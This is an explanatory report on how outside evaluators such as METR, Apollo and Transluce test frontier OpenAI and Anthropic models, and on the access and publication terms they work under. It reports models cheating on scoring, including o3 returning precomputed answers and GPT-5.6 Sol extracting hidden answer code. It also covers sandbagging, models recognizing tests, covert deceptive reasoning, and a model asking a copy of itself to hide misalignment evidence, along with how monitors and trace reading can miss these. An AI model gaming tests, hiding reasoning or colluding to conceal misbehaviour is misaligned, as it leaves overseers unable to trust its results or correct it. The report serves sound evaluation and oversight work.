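In 2024, METR recommended that evaluators add a safety margin for gaps in elicitation. METR said they should assume that a model will become more capable than it was in their tests, either because the developer keeps improving it or because outsiders do, particularly if they steal the weights. OpenAI says it also accounts for this uncertainty, but it doesn't quantify the allowance.

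By late 2025 METR was planning to move from judging one model at a time to periodically assessing each company as a whole. The assessments described in its *Progress Report* (2025) would draw on capability tests of the company's most advanced models, real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the company. They would depend less on which checkpoint an evaluator receives before a launch and more on what the company is willing to share.

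## What evaluators could see and publish

### Cheating in plain view

OpenAI reported that METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, and tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gives a breakdown for an early version of o3. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad suite of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR suspects o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder and METR used a different scaffold for them.

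The cheating was easy to recognize because it was visible in o3's code, and o3 often explained it. When METR asked for a fast graphics-chip routine, o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. In a code comment, o3 called this an "Ultra-fast solution for the Kaggle scorer". METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and it said no every time.

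Even so, METR probably missed some cases. It inspected suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the HCAST runs. When METR tried both methods on older runs by a different model, both caught the same two cases, the score check alone caught one more, and the AI reader alone caught another two. If the methods miss cases independently, that overlap suggests about six cases in all, including one that both missed.

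Sandbagging leaves much less evidence than cheating because a model can sandbag just by giving a wrong answer or stopping early, which models also do when they are trying their best. Cheating requires unusual behavior, such as overwriting a timer, and may produce a score that looks too good. METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but according to OpenAI's summary, sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be detectable in outputs, and detecting it reliably will probably require analysis of a model's internal reasoning.

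Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged on tests when this served their goals and they had plausible deniability. Apollo had supplied the goals and strongly nudged the models to follow them, so the result shows that the models could sandbag but is weak evidence about whether they did so in METR's tests.

### What reasoning traces add

METR got a limited look at o3's reasoning traces through a pilot with OpenAI. It built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. In the traces METR examined, o3's reasoning about cheating largely matched how it described the cheating in its output. METR liked this design because a developer can offer some outside assurance without handing over all its traces. But METR had to trust OpenAI to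 run the classifier properly, and the classifier wasn't designed to detect sandbagging.

METR could read GPT-5's traces itself in some assessments, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its reviewers learned from them that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested. In one trace, GPT-5 correctly identified METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge by name. Apollo, which also had some access to traces, found that GPT-5 acted covertly in about 4% of its test runs and showed deceptive reasoning beforehand.

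A trace is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. METR studied this with questions that a model couldn't answer without a clue. When the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its trace almost always gave a monitor enough information to tell that it had. In tests that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, GPT-5 was poor at following instructions about how to write its traces, so it would probably struggle to disguise them. These findings are more reassuring about complicated schemes than simple ones, because a model needs little reasoning to give up on a task but a good deal to lower its score believably across a whole suite.

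Training can make traces less reliable. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat more subtly or omit the incriminating reasoning. METR warned that if obvious reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to check more carefully.

The 81 transcripts METR examined for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only part of its evaluation. Fifty came from tests of misbehavior, such as whether the model would let an executive die to avoid being replaced. The other 31 came from RE-Bench, 11 of them from an early checkpoint. None came from HCAST, which supplied 90 of the 170 tasks used to estimate the time horizon. Even with perfect detection, finding no sandbagging in the 31 RE-Bench runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. If reviewers missed one case in five, that upper limit would be about 12%.

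METR put more weight on other evidence, such as the model's results matching both the long-term trend and OpenAI's expectations. To fake that agreement, the model would have had to underperform by a similar amount on many different tests.

### What developers can tell evaluators

METR could use the internal test results that OpenAI shared for GPT-4.5 and o3 to spot a mistake in its own set-up, but OpenAI decided which results to share.

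For GPT-5, METR added an assurance checklist covering things that are hard to learn by testing a model. OpenAI answered, for example, that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR said the background information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in previous pre-deployment evaluations.

In its answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI also said that it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model did no security-critical work without some human oversight. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling, including the 60 days METR had allowed for earlier internal use. Because that information is confidential, readers can't check why METR was satisfied.

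METR didn't verify any of these answers. OpenAI denied any "direct" training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, but rewards for final answers could still have shaped the reasoning indirectly. "No known evidence" against METR's results might mean that nobody had looked. Reading the traces can't rule out hidden misaligned reasoning either, because a model that had learned to hide it would produce clean traces.

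The assurances still have some value. OpenAI published a summary of its GPT-5 answers in the system card, and employees who know that something in it is wrong could contradict it, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

### Who approves the report

In a note on independence at the start of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR said it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight for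 that reason.

The same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with testers. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models, including versions and snapshots, as confidential. Under that clause, an evaluator that tested an early checkpoint would still need permission to publish its results after launch, because the public would have a different version. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

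OpenAI argues that these agreements let it share information and access it couldn't make public. Some testers received models without safety mitigations, and several could read traces. OpenAI believes outside testing protects it against "self-confirmation" and helps inform its release decisions. It offers every assessor compensation, which some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

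METR accepts much of this case. It sees value in developers sharing technical details in confidence, and considers it "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental leaks. But the approval right goes further than protecting confidential details requires. OpenAI can protect a training method without the power to stop METR from calling a model dangerous. A review for factual accuracy is also broader than the check for leaks that METR described, since a company could dispute an unwelcome conclusion as inaccurate. METR reports no such interference, but if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might never have known.

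### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and versions that don't refuse, with raw traces | Basic facts about training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
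| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal computations | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

On this scale, METR's evaluations of GPT-4.5 and o3 fall below AL1. METR had checkpoints and some internal results, but well under 20 business days of access. Even the lowest level includes raw traces, which METR largely lacked for o3. The evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come closer to AL1 because METR also had some traces and OpenAI's answers to its questions.

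Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability. o3 exceeded METR's projections, so it would have been a reasonable candidate for AL2. Fine-tuning might also have exposed any abilities that o3 was hiding. After testing GPT-5, METR said that models closer to dangerous levels might need stronger elicitation of this kind.

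Deeper access carries risks for developers. An evaluator could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, or leak ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risks of AL2 with existing protections, such as keeping the model on their own servers and using nondisclosure agreements. The access levels they propose don't cover publication rights, so an evaluator could reach AL3 and still need the developer's permission to report what it found.

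### More access, but no settled score

By mid-2026 OpenAI had dealt with two of the previous year's problems. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final checkpoint and raw traces, along with a "railfree" version of the model and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR still couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR made three estimates. The middle one, 71 hours, excluded the cheating runs and had a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

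The extra information was more useful for judging OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The publication terms, including OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions, were the same as in November 2025.

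### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents. Its main example was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose from problems much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. It called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-level access.

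Anthropic moved first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team had six members. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators would examine the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

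A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. METR's staff got company laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but could require redactions in narrow categories.

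Three weeks later, METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed the limits of such terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

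OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, which is closer to AL3 than anything METR had in 2025. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

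Two of the assessors published detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. The table compares their terms with METR's.

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
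|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything that depends on non-public information, including conclusions about risk | METR described the review terms in its reports |
| METR at Anthropic, as announced in October | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
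| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models matters because METR had argued since January 2025 that some dangers arise inside the company, before a model is released. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish what it finds. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted report, including findings withheld from the public.

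Critics compared the programme with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

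OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

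Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that involves broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.
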